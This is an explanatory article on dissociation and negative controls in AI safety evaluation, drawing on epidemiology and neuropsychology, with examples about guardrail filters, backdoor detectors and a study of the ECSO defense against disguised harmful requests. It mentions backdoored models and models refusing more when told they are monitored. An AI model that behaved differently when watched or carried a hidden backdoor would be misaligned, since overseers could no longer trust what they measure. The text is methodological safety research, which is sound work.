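# Dissociation controls in AI safety research

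## What is a dissociation control?

A dissociation control is a check on what caused a measured effect. When two explanations both fit a result, researchers look for another case where the explanations predict different results, and repeat the measurement there. In AI safety research, that case is usually another trained model, and the effect is often the apparent success of a safety measure.

Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous-looking requests to a chatbot. In tests, 100 harmful requests produce 40 harmful answers without the filter and 12 with it. But the filter also adds the line "A safety system is monitoring this conversation" to every request, and it cannot run without that line. The line itself may make the model refuse more often, so the developer tests the line without the filter, and harmful answers fall from 40 to 18.

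So the filter stopped only six more requests. It may be nearly useless, or it may be good but the line had already dealt with most of the requests it would have caught. The counts from this model are consistent with both explanations.

The developer therefore looks for another model on which the line alone has almost no effect, and finds one where it reduces harmful answers only from 41 to 40. On that model, the filter and the line together reduce harmful answers to 13. The line alone cannot account for a drop that large, so the developer attributes it to the filter. If harmful answers had stayed near 40, the developer would have had good reason to suspect that the line caused most of the drop on the original model.

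### The basic terms

Each of the developer's two models is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the exact values of all a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In an experiment, one checkpoint is a single subject, like one patient or one mouse in other fields. Two checkpoints of the same design can respond differently to the same text.

A *defense* is anything that developers add to a model, or train into it, to stop harmful outputs. The filter is a *guardrail*, a defense that runs as a separate program and does not change the model's weights.

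The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge, usually another model, rates the response as harmful. A lower rate is safer, and in the invented case it fell from 40% to 12%. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the system declines to answer. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, since some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, also measured refusals on harmless requests, because a defense can push the attack success rate close to zero by refusing everything.

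A *rival explanation* is a cause other than the claimed one that would produce the same reading. In this example, the rival explanation is the added line. If the developer credits the filter with the whole fall from 40 to 12, part of the effect credited to the filter is an *artifact*, which is a measured effect that comes from the method of measurement rather than from the property it is meant to measure.

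What counts as an artifact depends on the research question. WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* explains a definition by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. Under it, a result is an artifact if something disrupted the normal causal chain between the thing under study and what the researcher observes, and if that disruption interferes with what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist who wants to see the kidney has to discount the sparkles, while a doctor looking for stones wants to see them. Similarly, someone testing filters has to discount the effect of the added line, but someone studying how models respond to the idea of being watched would treat it as a finding.

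Negative and positive controls are tests whose right answer the researcher already knows. A sound method should detect the claimed property in a *positive control*, where it is known to be present, but not in a *negative control*, where it is absent. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook for researchers who work with health records, describes using both to check whether a study design produces correct answers.

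An audit in *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tested a single checkpoint both intact and with planted faults. The audit looks for leaks in language models and similar systems, where a later part of a text affects what the model computed for an earlier part. On the intact checkpoint, the measured leak was exactly zero. The auditors then planted four kinds of fault at four places in the model, and the audit located all 16. Without the planted faults, the zero would have been hard to interpret, because a broken audit would also have returned zero.

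### The two forms

A dissociation control can remove either of two things, and the results mean very different things depending on which.

In the *absent-property* form, the researcher runs the method on a checkpoint that lacks the property the method is supposed to find. For example, to test a tool meant to detect backdoors (hidden behaviors that someone has trained into a model to appear only on a secret cue), the researcher runs it on a checkpoint with no backdoor. If the tool raises an alarm, that alarm is an artifact, and similar alarms on suspect models are much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

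In the *absent-rival* form, the researcher picks a checkpoint that has the claimed cause but lacks the rival one. In the developer's second model, for example, the filter still runs but the line has almost no influence, so an effect that remains in this model cannot be due to the line.

People describe both kinds of checkpoint as ones that "should not show an effect", which is confusing because the phrase means something different for each. With an absent-property control, the checkpoint lacks the property, so a sound tool finds nothing. With an absent-rival control, the checkpoint would show nothing if the rival explanation were the whole story, but someone who believes in the filter expects an effect there. An effect on the control checkpoint therefore counts against the claim with an absent-property control and supports it with an absent-rival control.

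| What the checkpoint lacks | Who expects no effect | If an effect appears | If no effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed property | Anyone who thinks the method is sound | The method produced it, so it is an artifact | The method passes this test |
| The rival cause | Anyone who thinks the rival is the whole story | The rival is not needed to explain it | The rival remains a live explanation |

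The last column applies only if the test could have detected an effect. A filter that failed to load would also leave the second model's answers unchanged.

### Negative controls in the laboratory

The absent-property form is an ordinary negative control applied to a model. According to *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series*, the term "negative control" comes from laboratory assays, where technicians run negative controls alongside the real samples to validate the test.

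Suppose a biologist suspects that a cytokine, a signalling protein of the immune system, helps white blood cells kill bacteria. The biologist adds a preparation of the cytokine to a dish of white cells and bacteria, and more bacteria die. The cytokine may be the cause, but the fluid it came in may instead be toxic to bacteria, or a contaminant may have activated the white cells.

*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) describes three strategies that experimental biologists use to design a control for a case like this. The first is to leave out an essential ingredient. If the bacteria still die in a dish with the preparation but no white cells, the white cells were not killing them. The second is to inactivate the supposed active ingredient, for instance with an antibody that blocks the cytokine and leaves the rest of the preparation unchanged. The third is to look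 for an effect that the proposed mechanism could not produce. White cells with no receptor for the cytokine cannot respond to it, so if the preparation also makes them better at killing bacteria, something else in it is responsible.

All of these have counterparts in work on AI models. A network with random weights lacks the essential ingredient, training. A dummy filter that adds the same line to each request but blocks nothing contains the ingredient in inactivated form. Researchers call this a *sham intervention*, a procedure that matches the real one in every respect except the ingredient under test. And when a backdoor alarm goes off on a model with no backdoor, the proposed mechanism could not have produced that effect.

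Lipsitch and colleagues wanted to bring the practice into epidemiology, where researchers usually cannot assign people to treatments and have to compare groups that differ in many ways at once. A standard example treats suicide as an outcome of smoking. Smoking should not cause suicide, but smokers and non-smokers differ in ways that might affect suicide risk. If a study finds an association between the two, its comparison probably reflects those other differences, and its findings about smoking and disease need to be rechecked. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) now gives epidemiologists formal guidance on the practice.

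How much a clean negative control is worth depends on how closely it matches the real test. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which deals with false positives in science done with generative AI, puts this in terms of probabilities. Let *T* be the claim and *C* the positive reading that supports it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

Pr(*C* | *T*) / Pr(*C* | not *T*),

the chance of the reading if the claim is true, divided by the chance of the same reading if it is false. The negative control exists to measure the bottom half. Say a method has to pick the right item out of 100 and succeeds 90% of the time. If its success rate under the negative control falls to pure chance, 1%, the ratio is 90, which is strong evidence. If stray cues still give the answer away and the control succeeds 30% of the time, the ratio is only 3. A control that merely switches something off can miss those cues and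 make the evidence look much better than it is. The recommendation in *Phantom Evidence* is to match everything that could drive the reading, apart from the claimed property itself.

### Dissociations in neuropsychology

A negative control keeps the possible sources of error in place and removes the cause under study. The absent-rival form does the reverse, and its logic is closer to that of neuropsychology, where the word "dissociation" comes from.

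Neuropsychologists study people with brain injuries to learn how the mind is organized. If damage to one area impairs one ability and spares another, they call this a single dissociation. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* points out that the word refers to the pattern of test scores, not to a severed connection between two parts of the brain.

A single dissociation is weaker evidence than it looks. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why in 1955, in a discussion that the philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. Even if they can still tell things apart by touch, this doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch, because the visual task may be more fragile, so that moderate damage disrupts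 it first. Teuber had in mind Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a complex maze had serious trouble with it once they had lost more than about 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was, while rats in a simpler maze could lose as much as half and carry on. This difference doesn't imply that the brain has separate regions for hard and easy mazes.

Teuber's remedy was to look also for the opposite case, a patient with damage somewhere else who can no longer do such tasks by touch but has kept the visual skill. If the visual skill were merely more fragile, no such patient should exist. Teuber called the pair a *double dissociation*, and *Double Dissociation*, an encyclopedia entry by Caplan (2018), credits him with the term. A double dissociation is a pair of cases in which each of two effects occurs without the other. Teuber said that conclusive proof requires one,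 but later writers found this standard too lenient.

The filter test has the form of a single dissociation. On the developer's second model, the filter reduces harmful answers even though the line alone does not make the model refuse more. A double dissociation would also need a third model on which the line makes the model refuse more but the filter does not reduce harmful answers.

### Other names for the same practice

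Few AI researchers use the label "dissociation control". Zhang and colleagues use it for a check that one defense's apparent success did not come from images making the models themselves more likely to refuse. Other researchers use the same reasoning under different names, so a dissociation control is easier to recognize by its design than by its name.

Xiao (2026) calls it a derangement control in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*. Xiao fine-tuned a small code-writing model to complete programs that draw mechanical parts. Each program began with a header naming features of the intended part, such as a circle or a thin shape. When Xiao supplied a wrong header, the parts came out worse. One explanation is that the model had learned what the headers meant and followed the wrong instructions. A competing explanation is that any out-of-place header makes the parts worse,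 whatever its content.

So Xiao trained another version on the same headers, shuffled so that every program had a different program's header. This version was trained on the same text but could not learn what the headers meant. Among programs that ran, replacing a right header with a wrong one lowered the ordinary model's score for how well the part matched the intended features by 0.326, and the shuffled version's by 0.007. This is an absent-property control with a clear result. The shuffled version was a weaker model overall, but it scored high enough that a larger drop was possible. Xiao leaves open whether the ordinary model reads the features one by one or has only learned to detect when header and program disagree.

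*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses the term "yoked design", which comes from animal experiments in which two dogs received the same shocks but only one could end them. The language-model version uses two copies of one model. One copy's rewards depend on its answers, while the other receives rewards in episodes that the researchers chose without regard to its answers. If the copies later learn at different speeds, receiving rewards cannot by itself explain the difference, since both copies received them.

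In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, the usual control is to run a method on a network with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this among the "sanity checks" that Adebayo and colleagues proposed, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) calls it a "random-init control", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns it into a formal hypothesis test. Political scientists and economists use a similar control, the "placebo test", which looks for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold. According to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

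## What follows from a dissociation, and what does not?

A dissociation control works by subtraction: the researcher takes away one possible source of an effect and looks at how much of the effect is left. For a checkpoint *m*, the simplest way to write this is

*R*(*m*) = *P*(*m*) + *A*(*m*) + noise.

*R* is the size of the measured effect. *P* is the part that comes from the claimed property, and *A* is the part from the rival cause or the method itself. The noise is random variation, which averages out over enough repeated measurements. The researcher sees only *R*, so on a single checkpoint an *R* of 28 could be almost all *P*, almost all *A*, or a mixture.

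On a checkpoint where *P* = 0, the reading estimates *A*. Suppose a backdoor detector gives a suspect model a score of 34 out of 100. The researcher then runs the detector on a clean checkpoint, with the same design and similar training but no backdoor, and gets 21. With no backdoor to detect, all 21 points are artifact. If the artifact is equally large on the suspect model, the backdoor accounts for the other 13 points.

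On a checkpoint where *A* = 0, the reading estimates *P*. The developer's second model comes close to this case. The filter and its line of warning text together removed 28 harmful answers on each model, but on the second model the line alone removed only one, so *A* is about 1 and the filter's share is about 27.

On the original model, the line alone removed 22, and the same subtraction leaves only 6 for the filter. Either the filter works much worse on that model, or the effects of the filter and the line aren't additive.

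### The possible outcomes

If the additive model does hold, and the target checkpoint shows a clear effect, a control can come out in these ways:

| Control checkpoint lacks | Reading on the control | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The property | Near zero | The method adds little artifact, so the target's reading probably reflects the property |
| The property | Above zero, but smaller than the target's | Artifact explains part of the target's reading, and the difference estimates the property's share |
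| The property | About as large as the target's | Artifact alone could produce the target's reading, which stops being evidence for the property |
| The property | Larger than the target's | The artifact differs between checkpoints, or the property lowers the reading |
| The rival | About as large as the target's | The effect can occur at full size without the rival |
| The rival | Above zero, but smaller than the target's | Some effect can occur without the rival, which may supply the rest on the target |
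| The rival | Near zero | The rival may explain the whole effect, or the property may be missing or weak on the control |
| The rival | Larger than the target's | The effect doesn't need the rival, which may even have reduced it on the target |
| Either | In the opposite direction | Something differs between the checkpoints that the additive model leaves out |
| Either | Too noisy to tell | Nothing new |

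A large reading where the property is absent discredits the evidence for a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If the detector had scored the clean checkpoint at 34 too, its score would be no reason to think the suspect model has a backdoor, but the model might still have one.

### The assumptions behind the subtraction

A researcher who uses a reading from one checkpoint to interpret another has to assume that the two checkpoints are comparable. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare groups of people, and have worked out the assumptions in detail. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. People who get a flu shot tend to look after their health in other ways too, which medical records don't fully capture, so they might stay out of hospital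 more often even if the vaccine did nothing. The study therefore also counted hospital admissions for injuries, which a flu shot cannot prevent.

Vaccinated people had 0.83 times the risk of being admitted for an injury that unvaccinated people had. Their risk of being admitted for influenza after the flu season was 0.82 times as high. The vaccine thus appeared to prevent injuries almost as well as it prevented influenza, so the researchers concluded that their comparison was still biased.

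Injury admissions are a *negative control outcome* here, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. A *negative control exposure* is one that cannot affect the outcome of interest. A yearly wellness visit, for instance, is unlikely to cause or prevent a flu admission, but it indicates who looks after their health.

The control can reveal a bias only if the bias reaches it by the same path as it reaches the real measurement. Shi and colleagues call this *U-comparability*, where *U* is the hidden cause, in this case how carefully people look after their health. An outcome with no connection to *U* would show no difference between the groups, however biased the study was. Similarly, suppose the backdoor detector reacts to odd formatting in the suspect model's fine-tuning data. A clean checkpoint with no fine-tuning would score zero, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the detector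 has no artifact. A better control would be a checkpoint with the same fine-tuning and formatting but no backdoor.

The size of the artifact also has to carry over. In the vaccine study, plain subtraction is correct only if health-seeking behavior changes flu admissions and injury admissions by the same amount, and there is no particular reason why it should. The review explains how to correct for a difference in scale by using a control outcome and a control exposure together. Write *V* for vaccination, *Y* for flu admissions, *W* for injury admissions and *Z* for wellness visits. Suppose that all the relationships are straight lines, that *U* changes *Y* by *b* and *W* by *c* per unit, and that *U* itself differs by *d* between vaccinated and unvaccinated people and by *e* between people with and without wellness visits. The data then contain four associations:

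- *V* with *Y*: true effect + *bd*
- *V* with *W*: *cd*
- *Z* with *Y*: *be*
- *Z* with *W*: *ce*

Nobody can observe the bias, *bd*, directly, but the researcher can compute it by multiplying the *V*–*W* association by the ratio of the two *Z* associations, since *cd* × (*be* / *ce*) = *bd*, and then subtract it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that vaccinated people have 8 fewer flu admissions and 3 fewer injury admissions per 1,000, while people with wellness visits have 4 fewer flu admissions and 2 fewer injury admissions. The hidden cause then affects flu admissions twice as strongly as injury admissions (4 / 2), so the bias is 3 × 2 = 6 and the vaccine prevents 8 − 6 = 2 admissions per 1,000. Plain subtraction would have given 5. If wellness visits had no association with injuries, the formula would divide by zero. In that case, either there is no hidden cause or the controls are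 too weakly related to it to be useful.

A similar correction should work for the detector. Suppose the researcher also measures the detector's response to a nonsense phrase that nobody used as a trigger, and gets 25 on the suspect model and 20 on the clean one. If the rest of the artifact scales the same way, it is 1.25 times as large on the suspect model. The 21 points on the clean checkpoint then correspond to about 26 points of artifact on the suspect model, which leaves 8 points to attribute to the backdoor instead of 13.

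Another option is to use many controls. Shi and colleagues describe methods that estimate how bias varies across drug and outcome pairs with no causal link, then judge a new result against that spread. If 20 clean checkpoints scored 21 on average with a standard deviation of 6, a score of 34 would be only about two standard deviations above the mean. That would be suspicious, but much less striking than a 13-point difference from a single control might seem.

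Data alone cannot establish that a control is valid. Shi and colleagues recommend checking that the control is unaffected by the cause under study, that the suspected bias does affect it, and that it is common enough for a bias to be noticed. The first two checks depend on knowledge of the subject. For example, researchers studying the effect of a mother's smoking on her unborn child have used the father's smoking as a negative control exposure, because the parents share a household and a social background. But the father's smoke could also reach the child if the mother inhales it. Another team therefore measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in non-smoking pregnant women with smoking partners. They found low levels, which supports using the father's smoking as a control.

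With checkpoints, this knowledge comes mostly from the training history. A checkpoint that developers saved before they trained in a property cannot have been affected by that training. Studies of air pollution use *future* pollution as a control for the same reason, since it cannot have made anyone ill in the past. A checkpoint that once had the property is a riskier control. If a developer makes a "clean" model by training a backdoor out of the suspect one, traces of the backdoor may remain, and the researcher would then count them as artifact.

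An imperfect control can still be useful when it gives a null result. Shi and colleagues cite work on control exposures that might slightly affect the outcome. If such an exposure shows no association with the outcome, the result still supports the main finding, because both hidden bias and a small real effect would have produced an association. Similarly, a low detector score on a checkpoint that may have kept traces of a backdoor suggests that the detector isn't responding to an artifact, provided the detector works and the effects of the artifact and the traces don't cancel out. A high score would be much harder to interpret, because either could have caused it.

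### When the two causes interact

The additive model also assumes that *P* and *A* do not affect each other. If they do, the equation needs another term:

*R*(*m*) = *P*(*m*) + *A*(*m*) + *I*(*m*) + noise.

The interaction term *I* is the combined effect of the two causes minus the sum of their separate effects. It could explain the odd result on the developer's original model. Suppose that the filter without the line would remove 27 harmful answers there, as it does on the second model. The line alone removes 22. These add up to 49, but there were only 40 harmful answers to remove. The measured total was 28, so *I* would then be 28 − 27 − 22 = −21, which would mean that the filter and the line mostly stop the same answers.

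In this case the figure of 6 correctly measures how much the filter adds once the line is there, but it is badly wrong as a measure of how good the filter is. The developer couldn't find this out on the original model, because the filter cannot run there without the line. The second model comes close to providing the missing condition, a filter with no working line, but the developer still has to assume that the filter would do about as well on the original.

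Two components can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a safety program might ask a model to reread its answer and remove anything dangerous, and the model might comply only if a line of text has told it that someone is watching. Suppose the program and the line together remove 28 harmful answers, the line alone removes 4, and the two together remove 2 on a checkpoint that ignores the line. A researcher who sees the number drop from 28 to 2 on that checkpoint may attribute the whole effect to the line. But the program alone accounts for 2 of the 28 removals, the line alone for 4, and their interaction for the other 22.

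Whether there is an interaction can depend on the units. A filter that stops half of all harmful answers removes 20 out of 40. If a line has already reduced the 40 to 20, the same filter removes only 10. Its effect is smaller in number of answers but unchanged as a proportion. In the developer's example, the filter's effect differs even as a proportion. On the second model, the filter lets through 13 of the 40 harmful answers that remain with the line alone, about a third, and on the original model it lets through 12 of 18, or two thirds. The most likely reason is that the line had already stopped the requests that were easiest to catch.

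The best check is to measure one checkpoint under all four conditions: neither cause, each cause alone, and both. When that is impossible, the researcher should at least measure the effect of the rival alone on the target, as the developer did. Shi and colleagues list the absence of an interaction as one of the assumptions behind simple subtraction. They also show that a control outcome and a control exposure can together account for an interaction, provided the pair varies enough with the hidden cause to reveal its full influence.

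### How much evidence a control provides

The additive model describes the size of an effect. Many safety tests only return a verdict, such as alarm or no alarm, and probabilities are easier to work with for those. We then need to estimate the ratio from *Phantom Evidence*, usually called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if the property is present divided by its probability if the property is absent. Multiplying the odds that the property was present before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

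Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 90% of models with a backdoor, and on 3 of 20 clean checkpoints, or 15%. An alarm is then six times as likely on a backdoored model as on a clean one. If one suspect model in 100 has a backdoor, the odds start at 1 to 99, and an alarm changes them to 6 to 99, a probability of about 6%. If the detector still caught 90% of backdoored models but raised false alarms on only 1% of clean checkpoints, an alarm would bring the probability to about 48%.

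*Phantom Evidence* works through a more extreme case, in which a system uses a recording of a person's brain activity to reconstruct images they have seen. Modern systems use an image generator for the last step, and it produces realistic pictures whatever the brain data contain. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost worthless as evidence that the system has read anything from the brain.

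A control can also underestimate false positives if the researcher runs only part of the procedure on it. Suppose a single analysis gives a convincing result 2% of the time when the property is absent and 90% of the time when it is present, for a ratio of 45. If the researcher tries 20 independent analyses on the target and reports the best, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, when the property is absent, and nearly 100% when it is present. The ratio falls to about 3. Running only one analysis on the control would still give an estimated false positive rate of 2%. *Phantom Evidence* therefore recommends putting the control through the entire procedure, including the rule for choosing which result to report. If a team tuned the detector's settings on the suspect model, it should also tune them on the clean one.

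A property can also be absent in different ways. A checkpoint with no fine-tuning and one with harmless fine-tuning on unusual text both lack a backdoor, but a detector might raise far more false alarms on the second. *Phantom Evidence* therefore recommends that researchers report which kind of absence they measured. Ten clean checkpoints from one base model also provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, because they may share whatever feature the detector reacts to.

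Sometimes no clean control exists. If the property causes the features that the method looks for, removing the property also removes those features, so nobody can tell how the method would respond to the features alone. *Phantom Evidence* suggests using several imperfect controls to bound the false positive rate.

The same arithmetic applies to a control that lacks the rival cause. The developer needs to compare how likely a large drop on the second model would be if the filter works with how likely it would be if only the line works. If those chances were 80% and 5%, a large drop would be 16 times as likely if the filter works. But if the developer tried a dozen models and picked the one where the filter did best, a large drop would be more likely to occur by chance, and the ratio would be lower.

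### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

A researcher who says that a control "ruled out" a rival explanation could mean any of these:

- The effect can occur without the rival.
- The rival contributes nothing to the effect on this checkpoint.
- The rival contributes nothing on any checkpoint.

A dissociation supports only the claim that the effect can occur without the rival, and one good case is enough to support it. On the developer's second model, harmful answers fell by 28 although the line did almost nothing, so a drop of that size doesn't require the line.

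Davies describes a famous example from memory research. In the 1960s the leading theory held that new information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice tested KF, a patient with a severe head injury. When KF heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, yet he learned new material for the long term at a normal rate. Shallice had at first told Warrington that such a patient was theoretically impossible. This single patient was strong evidence that long-term learning doesn't need the kind of short-term memory he had lost, but his case did not show that this memory plays no part in learning for healthy people.

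To claim that the line has no effect on the second model, the developer has to precisely measure the effect of the line alone on that model. If harmful answers fall from 41 to 40 on only 100 requests, the true effect could easily be several points in either direction. Showing that an effect is close to zero requires a test designed for that purpose, such as an equivalence test. Even a precise estimate of zero for the line alone doesn't rule out an interaction, because the line might still have an effect when the filter is running.

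Neither result shows that the line contributes nothing on every checkpoint. In this example that claim is false, because the line alone removed 22 harmful answers on the original model. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, made a similar point about brain injuries, that a striking dissociation in one patient proves the pattern exists, but not that it is universal or even common. A general claim about the line would need a broad sample of checkpoints, or an understanding of why some models respond to it and others don't.

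The dissociation comes from the second model. It makes the filter a more plausible cause of the drop on the original model, but it doesn't measure how much of that drop the filter caused.

### Objections from neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what dissociations prove, and they have found several ways to go wrong.

Teuber worried that a dissociation may reflect only a difference in task difficulty, because damage may disrupt the more fragile of two tasks first. His remedy was to look also for a case with the opposite pattern of impairment, but Davies, drawing on Shallice's analysis, explains that even finding such a case can mislead.

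Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation, each doing better on a different task, even if the same system is damaged in both. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 95 on task I and 70 on task II, while a severely injured patient scores 20 and 40. The severely injured patient does worse on both tasks, so damage to one system could explain the scores if performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. In a stronger pattern, the first patient does better than the second on task I but worse on task II. A single system cannot produce that pattern, as long as more damage never improves performance on either task. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, add that researchers should use a statistical test to decide whether there is a dissociation, instead of judging by how the scores look.

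Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, raised a more radical objection using an artificial neural network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. The network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. According to Davies's account, removing 20% of the connections that lead from the letters toward the meanings mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the connections in a loop that refines the meanings impaired concrete words more. Concrete words relied more on the loop because their meanings had more features. A neuropsychologist following the usual reasoning would have wrongly inferred separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

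Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replied that this is largely a dispute over the word "module". The two groups of connections do different jobs, and concrete and abstract words depend on them to different degrees, so the dissociation did reveal something real about the network. Bullinaria was more skeptical of double dissociations in very small networks, where losing a single unit can change the output drastically. In earlier simulations by Bullinaria and Nick Chater, double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, and only single dissociations remained.

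In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) later tried a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. Damage to the connections among the meanings hurt only concrete words. They counted the mixed result as a double dissociation from damage in a single place. But their criterion was loose, because it required only that some copies do worse on one type of word and some on the other. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, a few may show the less common pattern by chance.

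Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that chance of this kind can explain apparent double dissociations in general. If damage has variable effects, some cases will fall at each end of the bell curve, and a researcher who publishes one case from each end will seem to have found two separate mechanisms. Davies reports a later experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow that shows how rare the extremes can be. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged 13,720 copies by removing a random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest definition, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

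Davies puts the chance of a double dissociation from this network at about 1.3 in a million, which matches the probability that two copies picked at random would form such a pair. A double dissociation between two randomly picked copies would therefore be very surprising under the single-network theory. But the 13,720 copies make about 94 million possible pairs, and 126 of those are double dissociations, so a researcher who searches all the pairs is certain to find one. The strength of the evidence for two mechanisms also depends on how often a network with two separate routes would produce a double dissociation, which the experiment did not measure.

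Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) was the opening editorial for a discussion of the problem in the journal *Cortex*. In an earlier framework, they had identified a stronger pattern, the *reversed association*, which does imply at least two processes. In a reversed association, two measures rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. If a single process drove both measures, and each responded to it in a consistent direction, they would either always move together or always move in opposite directions. Kadlec and van Rooij defend this framework in their contribution to the discussion.

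Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, argued that the inference from a double dissociation to separate systems fails even in everyday cases. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns, yet people digest both foods with nearly the same system, apart from some small chemical details. Backup strategies can also produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts of the body. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks. Chater still accepted that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it.

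Coltheart and Davies (2003) also joined this discussion in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, and Davies set out the position most fully in a later paper. On this view, a double dissociation is ordinary evidence and was never supposed to be a proof. Scientists ask which of the available theories best explains it, together with everything else they know. Counterexamples like Plaut's network add theories worth considering, but they don't make the evidence worthless. This seems right, and it fits the likelihood ratio, since a dissociation matters to the extent that one explanation makes it more probable than the others do.

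### Which objections apply to model checkpoints

Plaut's and Chater's objections concern inferences about how a mind is organized. They have little force here, because the developer only wants to know whether the filter can reduce harmful answers without the line, and the filter is known to be a separate program. The objections would apply fully to a researcher who fine-tuned a model, found that it stopped refusing harmful requests but could still do mathematics, and concluded that refusal and mathematics use separate parts of the network. Language models are networks too, and two abilities may share most of their machinery.

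The problem of task difficulty does carry over, mainly because models can have different starting points. If the second model had started with only 10 harmful answers, no filter could have removed 28. A line may also appear to have no effect on a model that already refuses nearly everything. The developer's two models started at 40 and 41, which makes the comparison much fairer.

A double dissociation, the neuropsychologists' remedy for task difficulty, is less reliable here because it depends on damage making both tasks harder. With defenses, one underlying trait can push two effects in opposite directions. For example, a more cautious model might respond more to the line, leaving fewer harmful answers for the filter to catch. Comparing a cautious model with an incautious one could then produce a perfectly crossed double dissociation from a single trait. A reversed association would rule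 out that explanation. If the filter removed 10, 20 and 30 harmful answers on three checkpoints while the line removed 5, 15 and 8, no single trait that consistently raised or consistently lowered each effect could account for the numbers.

Selection may be the most serious of the problems that carry over from neuropsychology. Developers can choose from a very large number of public checkpoints, and testing one more takes little effort, so they can easily keep looking until one gives the desired pattern. They can guard against this by choosing the control before they see its results and reporting every checkpoint they tried. They also have an advantage over neuropsychologists, who have to study whichever patients come to them. A developer can copy a checkpoint exactly, repeat the test on it, or train several controls that differ only in their random starting values.

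But two assumptions that neuropsychologists rely on are weaker for models. Davies lists them as *universality*, which holds that all healthy people have the same basic mental organization, and *subtractivity*, which holds that brain damage can remove components but not add new ones. Two checkpoints with the same design may have learned to do a task in different ways, so a result on one is weaker evidence about the other. Fine-tuning can also add behaviors as well as remove them. When a developer fine-tunes a model to ignore the warning line, the new checkpoint may also respond differently to harmful requests. The developer has to check for that before treating it as the same model without the rival.

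## How did the control work in the 2026 guardrail study?

*0%, 45%, or 99%*, the 2026 study that uses the name "dissociation control", is about how much of a defended system's safety comes from the defense itself. The researchers found that attack success fell steeply when they attached an unrelated image to harmful requests. They ran the control to answer a specific objection to this result, and it did. But they also found that most of the fall came from a flaw in the test setup, which the control could not have revealed.

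The researchers tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Some, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were hosted models, which a company runs on its own servers. Others were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the attacks, the researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and rewrote them to hide the harmful intent. They used two kinds of disguise, A and B. Each comparison used identical disguised texts, so the researchers could check request by request whether an image or a defense changed the outcome.

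### The defense and the unrelated image

The defense is ECSO, which Gou, Chen and colleagues described in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024). They designed it around a weakness they had noticed in vision-language models. When a malicious question came with a harmless picture, most of the models they tested gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time. Without the picture, nearly all the answers were harmless. Yet the models were good at recognizing harm in their own answers, and two of them classified answers as safe or unsafe with over 95% accuracy.

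ECSO uses that ability in four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual, with the image.
2. The same model receives the request and its own answer, and has to state whether the answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets that answer.
3. If it says yes, the model writes a description of the image, with the request as a guide to what matters.
4. The model answers the request again, with the description in place of the image and an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

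ECSO requires no extra training. Gou and colleagues reported that it raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model, by 37.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 71.3 on another. They did not test it on disguised requests.

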